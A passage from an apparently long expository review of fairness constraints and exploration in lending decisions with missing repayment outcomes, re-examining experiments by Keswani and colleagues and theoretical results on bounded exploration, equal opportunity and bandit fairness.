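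The miscited paper is also relevant because a lender that doesn't know its applicants' race can't calculate the acceptance rates that demographic parity compares. It would have to guess their race even to check this constraint, the only one that doesn't require data on outcomes.

### What a lender can infer without new outcomes

The approach of Kallus and colleagues, calculating every value of a disparity that fits the data, also works when outcomes are missing. Under its current rule, the bank has accepted 540 repayers in group A and rejected 160 people whose outcomes it doesn't know. If none of the 160 would repay, group A's TPR is 100%. If all of them would, it is 540/700, or 77%. In general,

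(accepted repayers) / (accepted repayers + rejected people) ≤ TPR ≤ 100%

For group B, the lower limit is 36/196, so the TPR is between 18% and 100%. The gap could therefore range from 82 points in group A's favour to 23 points in group B's favour. The true gap is 64 points in group A's favour, but the bank can't tell from its records alone which group is worse off.

These ranges also measure how much a constraint reveals. Under demographic parity at 20%, group B's range is 18–100%. At 60%, the range narrows to 56–100%, because the bank has then accepted 100 repayers and only the outcomes of the 80 people in the low band remain unknown.

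Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask whether a lender can improve a decision rule despite this uncertainty. They measure accuracy by each group's share of wrong decisions, and fairness by the difference in acceptance rates between groups. A rule is on the "fairness-accuracy frontier" if no other rule improves fairness or either group's accuracy without making one of the other two worse. The question matters legally in the United States, where an employment practice with a disparate impact can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well.

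The acceptance rates are known exactly, but each group's error rate is known only to within a range. Under the bank's current rule, that range is 12.5% to 32.5% for group A and 2% to 82% for group B. Checking every possible set of missing outcomes would be impractical, but Liu and colleagues prove that checking one is enough. In that set, each person whose outcome is missing defaults if the current rule would reject them and repays if it would accept them. This set is the most favourable to the current rule, so an alternative that beats the rule here will beat it whatever the true outcomes are.

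Suppose a new algorithm would reject a certain kind of applicant. Each group contains 100 such people, and loan officers accepted 70 of them in the past, of whom 60 repaid. Even if the other 30, whose outcomes are unknown, would all default, rejecting all 100 makes 60 mistakes per group, while accepting them makes 40. If the groups are equally large, accepting these people also leaves the gap in acceptance rates unchanged. The lender can therefore improve the algorithm for both groups without making any new loans. Liu and colleagues show how to construct, when such an improvement exists, the rule with the largest accuracy gain guaranteed for both groups.

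This method works only where many outcomes are already known. If loan officers had accepted 40 of the 100 people and all 40 had repaid, the other 60 might still all default, so accepting everyone would no longer be a certain improvement. If everyone the bank rejects is assumed to default, every rejection is correct and the method finds nothing to improve. The theorem also requires some known repayments and some known defaults for every combination of features, but the low score band has neither in either group. It also treats approving someone who defaults and rejecting someone who would have repaid as equally bad, although a default costs the bank more than twice what a repaid loan earns.

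Liu and colleagues also show that the ranges shrink to single values if two conditions hold. Acceptance must not depend on anything related to the outcome except the recorded features and group, and every kind of applicant must have some chance of acceptance. An exploring policy, as Kilbertus and colleagues define it, meets both conditions. The bank can't calculate a single value for group B's TPR until it has lent to some people in the low band.

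## What the direct comparison of the remedies found

Keswani and colleagues ran their algorithm with and without fairness measures and compared it with a constrained classifier without deliberate exploration. They concluded that disparities are smallest when a lender applies fairness measures to both its ordinary decisions and its exploration. That was true in one of their three tests. In another, the constrained classifier left a smaller gap than any version of the algorithm, and in the third it tied with the version that applied fairness measures to both.

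### How the experiment worked

The larger dataset, Adult Income, covers about 251,000 Californians. The task was to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year, and high income stood in for repaying a loan. One set of runs compared White people (93% of the sample) with Black people (7%). Another compared men and women, who were almost equal in number.

The researchers randomly split the data into 40 parts of about 6,300 people. The first part served as the lender's past records, and a new part arrived in each round. A method received income data only for the people it accepted. They repeated the procedure 50 times with new random splits.

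They simulated biased past decisions by revealing the outcomes of 90% of the high earners in the first part and only 10% of everyone else. (Their wording could also mean that high earners made up 90% of the revealed outcomes, which would have a similar effect.) They treated the people whose outcomes stayed hidden as past rejections and trained a starting model to imitate this split.

An acceptance gains 200 or loses 500, so it breaks even at a 71% chance of high income. The FDR limit was 15%.

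The second dataset, German Credit, describes 1,000 people who had taken out credit, 69% of them men, and labels each as a good or bad risk. The dataset was too small for many rounds, so the researchers drew 500 people with replacement for each round. The payoffs and the FDR limit were the same as for the first dataset.

They tested four versions of their algorithm, all of which explore:

- **No fairness:** the classifier's estimates guide exploration, and ordinary decisions have no fairness constraint.
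- **Exploit only:** ordinary decisions must also satisfy demographic parity.
- **Explore only:** exploration uses the "fair" sampling rule, and ordinary decisions have no fairness constraint.
- **Both:** the algorithm uses the parity constraint and the "fair" sampling rule.

The comparison also included two reference classifiers. FAIR-CLF has a parity constraint and an FDR limit, and is retrained every round on the outcomes available, without deliberate exploration. OPT-OFFLINE is trained once, on the first part of the data with everyone's outcome revealed, and has no fairness constraint. Only FAIR-CLF tests whether a constraint can replace exploration.

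### The results

The gaps in these tables are in percentage points, and revenue is the average per round. By race, the combination did best:

| Method | Revenue (thousands) | Acceptance gap | TPR gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fairness | 71.5 | 2 | 8 |
| Exploit only | 73.0 | 2 | 8 |
| Explore only | 74.7 | 3 | 7 |
| Both | 74.1 | 1 | 6 |
| FAIR-CLF | 71.1 | 3 | 11 |
| OPT-OFFLINE | 75.7 | 3 | 12 |

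FAIR-CLF's TPR gap was almost as large as that of OPT-OFFLINE, which has no fairness constraint. The two had the same acceptance gap, even though FAIR-CLF constrains that gap.

By gender, FAIR-CLF had much smaller gaps than the other methods in the table:

| Method | Revenue (thousands) | Acceptance gap | TPR gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fairness | 75.6 | 9 | 15 |
| Exploit only | 78.1 | 7 | 7 |
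| Explore only | 77.9 | 8 | 11 |
| Both | 78.0 | 7 | 8 |
| FAIR-CLF | 72.4 | 2 | 3 |
| OPT-OFFLINE | 80.4 | 10 | 15 |

Of the four versions of the algorithm, the exploit-only version had the smallest TPR gap and the highest revenue, as the paper acknowledges. The version without fairness measures ended with the same TPR gap as OPT-OFFLINE, which suggests that most of the gap between men and women didn't come from missing outcomes. Exploration moves a lender towards the most profitable rule, and here that rule itself seems to have a large gap.

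FAIR-CLF's small gap came with fewer acceptances of qualified people. At these payoffs, a method with revenue R and false discovery rate F accepts roughly

R × (1 − F) / (200 − 700F)

high earners per round. With an FDR of 13%, FAIR-CLF accepted about 580. Exploit only, with an FDR of 15%, accepted about 700. If 40% of people were high earners, half of them women, and women had the lower TPR, then about 22% of high-earning women got accepted under FAIR-CLF and 24% under exploit only. On these assumptions, women did slightly better under the method with the larger gap. The estimate is rough because it uses averages over all rounds.

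On German Credit, three methods tied for the smallest TPR gap in the table:

| Method | Revenue (thousands) | Acceptance gap | TPR gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fairness | 6.4 | 7 | 8 |
| Exploit only | 8.3 | 4 | 6 |
| Explore only | 9.4 | 7 | 8 |
| Both | 8.8 | 5 | 6 |
| FAIR-CLF | 8.7 | 5 | 6 |
| OPT-OFFLINE | 9.7 | 15 | 15 |

In this comparison, the differences in TPR gap among the four versions came entirely from the constraint. Changing the exploration rule raised revenue but did not affect the gap.

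The researchers' round-by-round plots show that TPRs rose over time for every group under their own algorithm. FAIR-CLF sometimes reached high TPRs, but in many settings its TPRs stopped rising or fell. A lender that relies on a constraint alone may therefore keep its groups roughly equal while still rejecting many qualified people in both.

### Group size as a possible explanation

The size of the smaller group may explain why the constraint alone did so badly when groups were defined by race and so well when they were defined by gender.

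| Test | Smaller group's share | FAIR-CLF's TPR gap | TPR gap with both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, race | 7% | 11 | 6 |
| German Credit, gender | 31% | 6 | 6 |
| Adult, gender | About half | 3 | 8 |

This is an inference from three results, and Keswani and colleagues didn't test it. It is plausible because FAIR-CLF accepted about 700 people per round in the race test. If it accepted both groups at similar rates, each round added only about 50 new records of Black people and around 650 of White people. In the gender test, each group supplied hundreds of new records per round.

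The way FAIR-CLF applies its constraint could make the shortage worse. According to the paper, it trains on the labelled data, so it apparently compares acceptance rates only among people it has already accepted. A lender could instead compare the rates among all applicants. The constraint would then respond when the lender rejects most of a group, and it might have produced better results in the comparison by race.

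Other explanations are possible. The groups may differ in their shares of high earners or in how well the recorded features predict income. Varying the size of one group while keeping everything else fixed would distinguish between these explanations.

### How certain the differences are

The paper gives a spread for each average. For example, the combination's TPR gap by race averages 6 points, with a spread of 4. These spreads are labeled standard errors in the table for race and German Credit, but standard deviations in the table for gender. The conference version by Keswani and colleagues also labels them standard errors for race and German Credit.

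A standard deviation measures how much individual runs vary, while a standard error measures the uncertainty in their average. With 50 independent runs, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √50, or about a seventh of it. The next table shows what each reading implies for differences in the TPR gap, treating the runs of different methods as independent.

| Comparison | Difference | Standard error if spreads are standard errors | Standard error if spreads are standard deviations |
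| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race: both against no fairness | 2 lower | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| Race: both against explore only | 1 lower | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Race: both against FAIR-CLF | 5 lower | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| Gender: both against exploit only | 1 higher | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Gender: both against FAIR-CLF | 5 higher | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| German Credit: both against FAIR-CLF | None | 8.5 | 1.2 |

If the spreads are standard errors, none of these differences is distinguishable from chance. If they are standard deviations, the two large differences from FAIR-CLF are about four and ten standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain either.

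With 50 runs, the spreads must be standard deviations, or something close to them, rather than standard errors. FAIR-CLF's TPR gap by race averages 11 points with a spread of 8. If 8 were the standard error, the standard deviation would be about 57 points, but a quantity between 0 and 100 points that averages 11 can't have a standard deviation above about 31.

The experiment reliably shows that FAIR-CLF did worse than the combination by race and better by gender, but it doesn't reliably distinguish the combination from its closest competitor among the four versions. By race, the combination's advantage over explore only is one standard error. By gender, its disadvantage against exploit only is just under two standard errors, and rounding to whole points could account for much of that difference.

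Without a constraint, the "fair" sampling rule lowered the TPR gap by 4 points for gender, which is clearly more than chance, and by 1 point for race, which could be chance. The gender result is surprising because the printed formula makes little difference when the groups are the same size. Women may have made up well over half of the explore region, or the program may have used a different formula.

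Even these smaller standard errors reflect only the randomness of the runs, not how much the results would change with data from another state or lender.

### What small groups do to the measured gap

The size of a group also affects the measurement itself. Suppose a classifier accepts a share p of qualified people in both groups, so the true gap is zero. In a round with n(A) and n(B) qualified people, the measured gap will still average about

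0.8 × √[p(1 − p) × (1/n(A) + 1/n(B))]

because random variation pushes the two rates apart, and the absolute difference is never negative. If 40% of each racial group are high earners, a round contains about 176 qualified Black people and 2,330 qualified White people. With p at 26%, roughly the combination's rate, the formula gives almost 3 points. For gender, it gives about 1.4.

On German Credit, if 70% of people are good risks and p is 18%, a perfectly equal classifier would show a gap of between 3 and 4 points. The 6-point gap that three methods share is not far above that.

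This calculation assumes that the researchers averaged absolute gaps over single rounds, as their definitions suggest. Random variation affects all the methods in a test, so it doesn't explain FAIR-CLF's large gap by race, but it makes the smallest gaps hard to compare across tests.

### How the design affects the comparison

Keswani and colleagues hid outcomes in the starting data according to income, at the same rates in both groups. If 40% of one group and 30% of the other were high earners, the records would cover 42% of the first group and 34% of the second. This bias differs from the one that usually motivates exploration, because neither group would be almost absent or lose a whole band of applicants, the way group B did in the bank example.

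This kind of selection also makes the starting data too optimistic. When the records keep 90% of high earners and 10% of everyone else, the odds of high income are nine times too high. Someone with a 50% chance appears to have a 90% chance, and someone with a 20% chance appears to have a 69% chance. A classifier trained on these records will accept too many people, and the bad outcomes will correct it without any exploration. The bank in the example was too pessimistic about group B, and that error doesn't correct itself. The experiment may therefore understate how much a lender needs exploration.

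The known high earners in each group were a random sample of that group's high earners, as in Blum and Stangl's theorem. An equal opportunity constraint would therefore have been a natural test of Blum and Stangl's position, but FAIR-CLF used demographic parity.

The experiment did not include a fifth classifier with neither remedy, so the amount by which FAIR-CLF's constraint reduced the gap compared with doing nothing can't be measured. OPT-OFFLINE can't serve as that baseline because it sees outcomes that a real lender would lack.

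Comparing FAIR-CLF with the exploit-only version comes closest to isolating the effect of exploration, since both have a parity constraint. Moving from FAIR-CLF to the exploit-only version, which adds exploration, lowered the TPR gap from 11 to 8 points by race, raised it from 3 to 7 by gender, and left it at 6 on German Credit. But the methods also differ in other ways, because the exploit-only version applies its constraint only in the exploit region and loosens its FDR limit on ordinary decisions over time, while FAIR-CLF has no such schedule.

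These other differences could matter because the algorithm explored so little. Over all rounds, the exploration budget totals about 85% of one round's ordinary acceptances. In the race test, that is roughly 650 exploratory acceptances out of about 31,000. If 7% of the exploratory acceptances went to Black people, the algorithm accepted about 45 Black people through exploration in the entire run. Under the "fair" rule as printed, that number could have been as low as four.

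The algorithm also kept losses within the limit less reliably than the theorem guarantees. On the Adult data, its average FDR was 15%, equal to the limit, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so it must have exceeded the limit fairly often. In the last eight rounds, the schedule allowed an FDR slightly above 15% on ordinary decisions, up to 15.7% in round 40.

Both datasets are fixed, so no decision changed anyone's income or creditworthiness. German Credit also contains only people who received credit, so it lacks the rejected applicants whom exploration is supposed to reach. With 500 draws per round from 1,000 people, nearly everyone has appeared after ten rounds. Later rounds therefore test the methods partly on people whose outcomes have already been observed. But the model has only eight features, which limits how much it can memorise.

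Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets probably differ from the true populations, and call for simulations in which the true distribution is available.

### The rival exploration methods

The researchers also compared their algorithm with the exploring policies of Kilbertus and colleagues, FairAll by Rateike and colleagues, and a bounded exploration method by Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh. Bounded exploration sometimes accepts people below the current cutoff, but never anyone below a second, lower cutoff.

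| Method and test | Revenue (thousands) | FDR | Acceptance gap | TPR gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploring policy, race | 44.9 | 12% | 3 | 9 |
| Exploring policy, gender | 66.1 | 20% | 15 | 23 |
| Exploring policy, German Credit | 9.7 | 24% | 11 | 9 |
| Bounded exploration, race | −14.7 | 35% | 12 | 12 |
| Bounded exploration, gender | −45.3 | 47% | 9 | 2 |
| Bounded exploration, German Credit | −1.7 | 29% | 8 | 6 |
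| FairAll, race | −17.2 | 12% | 2 | 2 |
| FairAll, gender | −17.1 | 12% | 2 | 2 |
| FairAll, German Credit | 2.2 | 25% | 4 | 5 |

On the Adult data, all three rivals earned less than every version of the new algorithm. But the comparison put them at a disadvantage, because none was designed to keep the FDR below 15% and the researchers had to adapt some of them to the experiment.

The exploring policy used a break-even probability of 60%, as in earlier experiments by Kilbertus and colleagues, but the payoffs in this experiment imply 71%. The policy therefore treated someone with a 65% chance of high income as a profitable acceptance, although accepting that person loses 45 on average. It also included a demographic parity penalty, which is a form of fairness constraint. Its TPR gap by gender was still 23 points, so combining exploration with a fairness constraint doesn't guarantee a small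 disparity.

The paper attributes this policy's low revenue to a high number of false positives. That explanation doesn't fit the race test, where the policy's average FDR was lower than the new algorithm's. A more likely reason is that it accepted too few people, perhaps only half as many.

On German Credit, the same policy matched the revenue of OPT-OFFLINE. Its TPR gap was 3 points larger than the combination's, but it accepted many more good risks, around 230 per round compared with about 64 by the formula used earlier. The 15% limit explains some of the difference in acceptances, because a lender with these payoffs stays profitable up to an FDR of about 29%.

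FairAll had the smallest TPR gap by race, but it lost money. An average FDR of 12% would normally be profitable, so the losses must come from a few very bad rounds. Keswani and colleagues say that FairAll made many false positives at the start. If 40% of people are high earners, accepting everyone in one round loses about 1.4 million, which lowers the average over 40 rounds by about 35,000. So FairAll's result may depend mostly on its first round or two. Its small gaps could also come from accepting nearly everyone or nearly no one.

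The bounded exploration method was built around a single score, such as a credit score. The researchers used its published code but changed the main loop so that it received one batch per round. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing*, a 2025 extension by the method's inventors, reports that bounded exploration made decisions more accurate and fairer on the original Adult data, on FICO scores and on Retiring Adult, the collection from which Keswani and colleagues took their Adult data. The paper also reports smaller losses than with exploration without a lower cutoff. Each team reports better results for its own method, and the two used different set-ups, so neither result establishes how bounded exploration would perform for a lender that uses many features and has a strict limit on losses.

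### Later comparisons

No independent replication appears to have been published. *Cost Efficient Fairness Audit Under Partial Feedback* cites the algorithm but studies how to measure a disparity cheaply and does not retest the remedies. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi and colleagues also cite the algorithm without rerunning it, but their simulations provide separate evidence on the same question.

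Those simulations compared SELLF, which has both a fairness penalty and an exploration penalty, with three algorithms that had a fairness aim but no exploration aim. The table shows the true gaps from the lending simulation described earlier and from the bail and school admission simulations. Each simulation uses a different definition of fairness.

| Simulation | What the gap compares | Fairness aim only | SELLF |
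| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lending | True positive rates | 30 to 41 | 3 |
| Bail | Shares of correct decisions | 6 to 13 | 5 |
| School admission | Shares of qualified people | 14 to 18 | 12 |

The combination did best each time, but by a wide margin only in lending. In that setting, the other algorithms measured the TPR gap on accepted people, so their constraint could have no effect. The study also left out demographic parity, the constraint that FAIR-CLF uses.

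Valdrighi and colleagues then held the fairness penalty fixed and varied the weight on the exploration penalty, using the lending simulation and the gap in correct decisions. With weights below 0.1, the measured gap drifted away from the true gap during training. A weight of 0.1 gave the smallest true gap. A weight of 0.2 gave the largest, because the lender accepted too many people who later defaulted.

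Valdrighi and colleagues' later paper, *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, does test demographic parity without exploration. In its lending simulation, applicants' credit scores respond to the lender's decisions, and the lender retrains 400 times with a penalty on the difference between the groups' average model scores. Missing outcomes can't distort this penalty, but a lender that retrained only on accepted applicants still ended up further from the full-information model than one using the paper's new method. Adding data from earlier rounds hardly helped.

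The new method plans for the worst plausible outcomes among rejected people. It assumes that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying, and uses past borrowers to estimate a range for each rejected applicant's chance. By the end, the average range was 16% to 24%, and the lender's model performed almost as well as one trained on everybody's outcomes. This is the best result for a constraint without exploration in these later studies, but the lender has to know how quickly the chance of repayment can change from one applicant to the next. In the main experiment, the researchers supplied the correct figure. The results changed little when the figure was wrong by up to half, but a lender can't learn it from accepted people alone. In another experiment, the researchers estimated it by accepting a small number of applicants at random.

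## When constraints speed up exploration and when they slow it down

The benefits of the two remedies don't simply add up when a lender uses both, because a constraint changes whom the lender accepts outright and therefore whom it has left to explore. Some constraints also apply to the exploratory acceptances. In the experiment by Keswani and colleagues, adding a parity constraint to an exploring algorithm cut the TPR gap by gender from 15 points to 7, but left the gap by race at 8.

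### How bounded exploration works

*Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2022) introduced the bounded exploration method that Keswani and colleagues included in their comparison. In its model, each applicant has a single score, and the lender estimates how scores are distributed among qualified and unqualified people in each group. The lender then picks the cutoff, θ, that would make the fewest mistakes under these estimates, subject to a fairness constraint if it has one. The paper assumes that the lender knows the shape of each distribution and is wrong about only one number, such as the median.

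In each round, the lender:

1. Accepts everyone who scores at least θ.
2. Calculates a lower bound, LB, and rejects everyone below it.
3. Accepts each person between LB and θ with probability ε.
4. Updates its estimates using the outcomes.

The lower bound satisfies

F₀(LB) = 2F₀(ω₀) − F₀(θ)

where F₀(x) is the estimated share of unqualified people who score below x, and ω₀ is their estimated median score. If the estimates are right, half of the unqualified people between LB and θ score below ω₀. If the lender observes a different split, it replaces ω₀ with the median it actually found in that range.

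Suppose a lender believes that unqualified people's scores follow a normal distribution with a median of 600 and a standard deviation of 50. Its cutoff is 650, so its lower bound is 550. If the true median is 580, about 59% of the unqualified people with scores between 550 and 650 score below 600. The median for everyone in that group is 592, which the lender uses as its estimate in the next round.

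A lender can explore less deeply by using a higher percentile as its reference point. With the 60th percentile instead of the median, the lower bound in this example would be 582.

### What the theorems and tests show

Theorem 1 concerns a lender that learns only from people above its cutoff. It ends up overestimating the scores of both qualified and unqualified people. In the example, unqualified people who score above 650 have a median of about 667, far above the true 580. A lender that takes this figure at face value will raise its cutoff, and will then see even fewer low scores. (Selection by score leaves the repayment rate at each score undistorted, as explained earlier, but it does distort the distribution of scores, which this method relies on.)

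Theorem 2 in the extended paper, *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing*, shows that bounded exploration brings the estimates to their true values in the long run. This result requires single-peaked distributions, an exploration probability that stays above zero, and a cutoff that stays between the estimated reference points for unqualified and qualified people.

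The one-parameter assumption weakens this argument for exploration. If the lender knew everything about the distribution except its median, it could correct for the cutoff without making any trial loans. Scores above 650 thin out faster if the median is 580 than if it is 600, so the lender could estimate the median from the accepted applicants alone. Exploration is more valuable when the distribution's shape is also uncertain, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. The researchers did try a version with an unknown mean and variance.

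They also tested the method on the original Adult data, with white and non-white people as the groups. They combined four features into one score, which reduced performance by about 5%, and used 2.5% of the data to form the initial estimates. The method corrected most of the estimates. It fell short for high-earning non-white people, since the dataset contained only 1,080 of them, but succeeded when the researchers added synthetic people to that group. On FICO data, it corrected the estimates for both groups.

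These were fairly easy tests. According to the parameters in the extended paper, the initial estimate for high-earning non-white people implied an average score of 0.33, close to the true average of 0.36. The researchers had also chosen a family of distributions that fitted the full data well.

### Why a constraint can slow the correction

Under Proposition 1, a constraint that lowers a group's cutoff slows the correction of that group's estimates, while one that raises the cutoff speeds it up. This seems backwards, since a lower cutoff means more acceptances and more known outcomes, and Yang and colleagues describe lowering the cutoff as a form of exploration.

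This happens because the lower bound moves in the opposite direction from the cutoff. The lender in the example needs equal shares of unqualified people on either side of 600. If a constraint lowers the cutoff from 650 to 625, the lower bound rises from 550 to 575, which halves the exploration range.

The table shows what happens with 1,000 unqualified applicants and an exploration probability of 10%. The lender's initial estimate of the median is 600, and the true value is 580.

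| Cutoff | Exploration range | Known outcomes | Outcomes the method uses | New estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 675 (raised by a constraint) | 525–675 | 112 | 86 | 587 |
| 650 (no constraint) | 550–650 | 145 | 73 | 592 |
| 625 (lowered by a constraint) | 575–625 | 220 | 54 | 598 |

With the lower cutoff, the lender takes longer to fill a batch of usable records, and each batch changes the estimate less. The higher cutoff means fewer ordinary loans for the group, but the lender learns faster because it gives the group more trial loans, some of them to people with lower scores.

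In simulations with synthetic data, an equal opportunity constraint lowered the minority's cutoff and slowed the correction of its estimates. Requiring the same cutoff for both groups had the opposite effect. The extended paper reports results on Adult and FICO data that are consistent with the proposition.

A strong constraint can eliminate the exploration range. In the example, if the constraint lowers the cutoff to 600, the lower bound is also 600 and nobody is left to explore. A cutoff below 600 violates the condition in Theorem 2, so the guarantee no longer applies.

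### How general the slowdown is

The slowdown depends on two features of this particular method.

The method discards most of the outcomes above the cutoff. It keeps each one with probability ε, so that people above and below the cutoff are equally likely to appear in the data. In the table, the constraint increases the known outcomes from 145 to 220, but the method uses only 54 of them. A lender could instead keep all 220 and use inverse propensity weights.

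Second, the lower bound depends on the cutoff. Suppose the lender kept exploring down to 550 after the constraint lowered its cutoff to 625. It would observe about 238 outcomes, including all those it would have observed without the constraint. With suitable weights, the constraint could then only add information.

The effect of a constraint also depends on the exploration probability, ε. If the lender accepts everyone in the exploration range, it always learns fewer outcomes when the range narrows. In the example, the constraint reduces the number of known outcomes when ε is above about 36% and increases it when ε is lower. On the Adult data, the researchers lowered ε by 0.1 after every 10,000 people. If ε started at 1, as in their pseudocode, it was still about 0.6 at the end. That experiment therefore provides little evidence about lenders that explore rarely.

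Proposition 1 is a useful warning for designing a combined method, but it doesn't show that constraints generally slow learning. It also covers only constraints on ordinary decisions. Yang and colleagues place no fairness requirement on exploration, and acknowledge that their method could create more opportunities for some groups than for others.

### When every decision has to be fair

Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, require the fairness constraint to hold for the true population in every round, including exploration rounds, even though the lender knows almost nothing about that population at first. They mainly equalise false positive rates, the shares of unqualified people accepted in each group, but their results also apply to equal opportunity as defined here.

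A cap on the gap between groups' false positive rates can prevent the extra exploration that would help a lender learn about the group the cap is meant to protect. Suppose a lender accepts 20% of the unqualified people in each group, then makes trial loans to a random tenth of the people it rejects in group B. Group B's false positive rate rises to 28%, 8 points above group A's. If the cap is 5 points, the lender has to explore group B less or explore group A too.

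Their algorithm avoids this problem by exploring first:

1. Accept everyone for an initial period. Both groups' false positive rates are 100%, so the gap is zero.
2. Use the outcomes to find rules whose measured gap is small enough.
3. For the remaining applicants, choose only among those rules and random mixtures of them, and keep learning which is most accurate. A small amount of random acceptance continues.

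The lender can't measure the gap exactly, so it needs some slack between the unfairness it aims for and the unfairness it is permitted. If it competes with the most accurate rule whose gap is at most γ, its own rules must be allowed a slightly larger gap, γ′. The paper measures performance by regret, which is the number of extra mistakes the lender makes compared with that rule. For T applicants and any a between 1/4 and 1/2, the algorithm achieves, ignoring constants and logarithms,

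regret ≈ T^(2a) with slack γ′ − γ ≈ T^(−a)

With a million applicants, a slack of about 3 percentage points gives a regret of about 1,000 mistakes. Reducing the slack to 1 point raises the regret to about 10,000. At 0.1 points, the regret is as large as the number of applicants, so the guarantee is worthless.

No algorithm can do much better. The proof uses two almost identical populations and two fairly accurate rules, one fair in the first population and the other fair in the second. Telling the populations apart takes roughly 1/slack² applicants. Until it has seen that many, a lender that must be fair in both populations has to spend much of its time accepting everyone or rejecting everyone, and it is wrong about half of them.

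The regret bound, which makes the losses from the constraint look small, assumes that unqualified people from each group make up a fixed share of applicants. In the bank example, only about 42 of every 1,000 applicants are unqualified members of group B. To estimate what share of them a rule accepts, with a standard error of 3 percentage points, the bank could need about 280 of them, which would mean seeing about 6,600 applicants. If it accepted everyone in the meantime, it would earn about 78 per round instead of 100. The loss would be much larger where most applicants default.

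### Never favouring a worse candidate

*Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) applies a fairness rule to individuals. In each round, a lender sees one applicant from each of k groups and gives one of them a loan. The rule requires that, with high probability, the lender never gives a worse applicant a higher chance of the loan than a better one, however little it knows about them.

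A lender that knew every applicant's quality would satisfy this rule automatically by always picking the best one. The difficulty is learning who that is. Standard algorithms often choose an option because it is uncertain and might turn out to be good. The rule doesn't let a lender favour a little-known group for that reason, because the group might be worse.

In the simplest version, each group has a fixed average quality. The algorithm, FairBandits, keeps a confidence interval for each group's average and gives two groups equal chances while their intervals overlap, either directly or through a chain of other groups' intervals. Suppose the intervals for three groups are 0.40–0.55, 0.50–0.65 and 0.60–0.75. The lender can already tell that the third group is better than the first, but each might equal the second, so all three must get the same chance. The algorithm permanently drops a group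 once no chain of overlaps connects it to the leading group.

A lender choosing among k groups can start to do well after a number of rounds proportional to k without the fairness rule, but needs a number proportional to k³ with it. Joseph and colleagues prove that no algorithm that follows the rule can avoid this slowdown. In their hardest case, neighbouring groups either differ in quality by about 1/(3k) or don't differ at all. Telling which is true takes about k² observations per group, and until then the lender has to spread its loans over all k groups.

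With two groups, k³ is 8 and k is 2, so ignoring constants, the number of extra rounds is modest. With ten groups, k³ is 1,000 and k is 10. The required number of rounds also depends on how applicants' quality relates to their features. It grows only polynomially with the number of features if the relationship is linear, but exponentially if an applicant is qualified only when some unknown set of yes-or-no features are all present.

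The same rule can also force a lender to explore. The bank in the example rejects group B's middle band because of an untested estimate. It has no repayment records for these people, so it can't show that they are less likely to repay than group A's middle band. Under a version of this rule, it would have to give both bands the same chance of a loan until their records differed clearly.

### Constraints that supply exploration

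Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, study a constraint that requires similar people to have similar chances. If p(x) is the chance of acceptance for someone with features x, then for any two people,

|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

A smaller L makes the constraint stricter. If scores run from 0 to 1 and L is 5, the chance of acceptance can rise from zero to one only over a score range of at least 0.2, so the lender can't use a sharp cutoff. It has to decide at random for some people near the boundary, and those decisions continue to produce information. The algorithm accepts half of all applicants at random during an initial period, then needs no further deliberate exploration.

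When L is large, the loss caused by the constraint is roughly proportional to 1/L². But the constraint makes the best rule harder to find, because that rule depends on how people are distributed along the whole boundary. With d features, the regret grows roughly as √T when d is at most 3, and as T^((d−2)/(d−1)) when d is larger. For ten features and a million applicants, the regret is about 215,000, compared with 1,000 under √T growth, ignoring constants.

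The result also assumes that payoffs are linear in the features and that applicants are spread continuously across all possible values. The best rule always rejects anyone more than 1/L below the boundary, so the lender learns about these people only by extrapolating from others. This would fail if group B's low scorers didn't follow the same line as its high scorers. For discrete features, the researchers use a different algorithm that deliberately favours uncertain options.

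Another way to guarantee new outcomes for every option is to require a learner to choose each one at least a fixed fraction of the time, as Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2019) do in *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem*. When this rule is combined with a standard learning algorithm, the learner's regret relative to the best policy that meets the same minimums stops growing. This comparison doesn't count the reward lost by making the required choices.

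### When combining them should help

A constraint that depends on missing outcomes can't be enforced reliably without exploration. *Minimax Optimal Regret for Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) proves a version of this for a constraint based on counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened under different circumstances. It constructs two environments that produce identical records under every policy but require different fair decisions, so no policy can keep both its regret and its fairness violations low in both environments.

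Forced exploration can become rare over time. *Signed Exposure* (2026), which studies how platforms direct attention to people, uses a forced exploration rate of 1/√t in round t, which falls to 1% by round 10,000. If the pool of people is fixed and some further assumptions hold, this is enough for the system to learn its fairness constraint, and the average violation falls to zero.

The bank example shows how a constraint can in turn help exploration. Under the FDR limits used earlier (20% overall and 16% on ordinary loans), the bank could make 34 exploratory loans per round. If it spread them evenly over everyone it rejects, each of group B's two unknown bands would get 8 or 9. If the bank must also equalise acceptance rates across all applicants, it accepts all 80 people in group B's middle band as ordinary borrowers. It can then make only 30 exploratory loans, because it makes fewer ordinary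 ones, but the middle band no longer needs any. If the bank spreads the 30 over the two low bands, group B's low band gets 10. The bank then gets 90 new outcomes from group B per round, compared with 17 from exploration alone.

This works because the constraint leads the bank to accept people whose outcomes are missing from its data, and the bank uses all the new records while continuing to explore below its new cutoff. If the bank had instead met the constraint by reducing group A's acceptance rate to 20%, it would have made only 200 ordinary loans. The same limits would then have allowed only 10 exploratory loans, and the constraint would have slowed exploration in both groups.

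## Quotas and exploration bonuses in hiring

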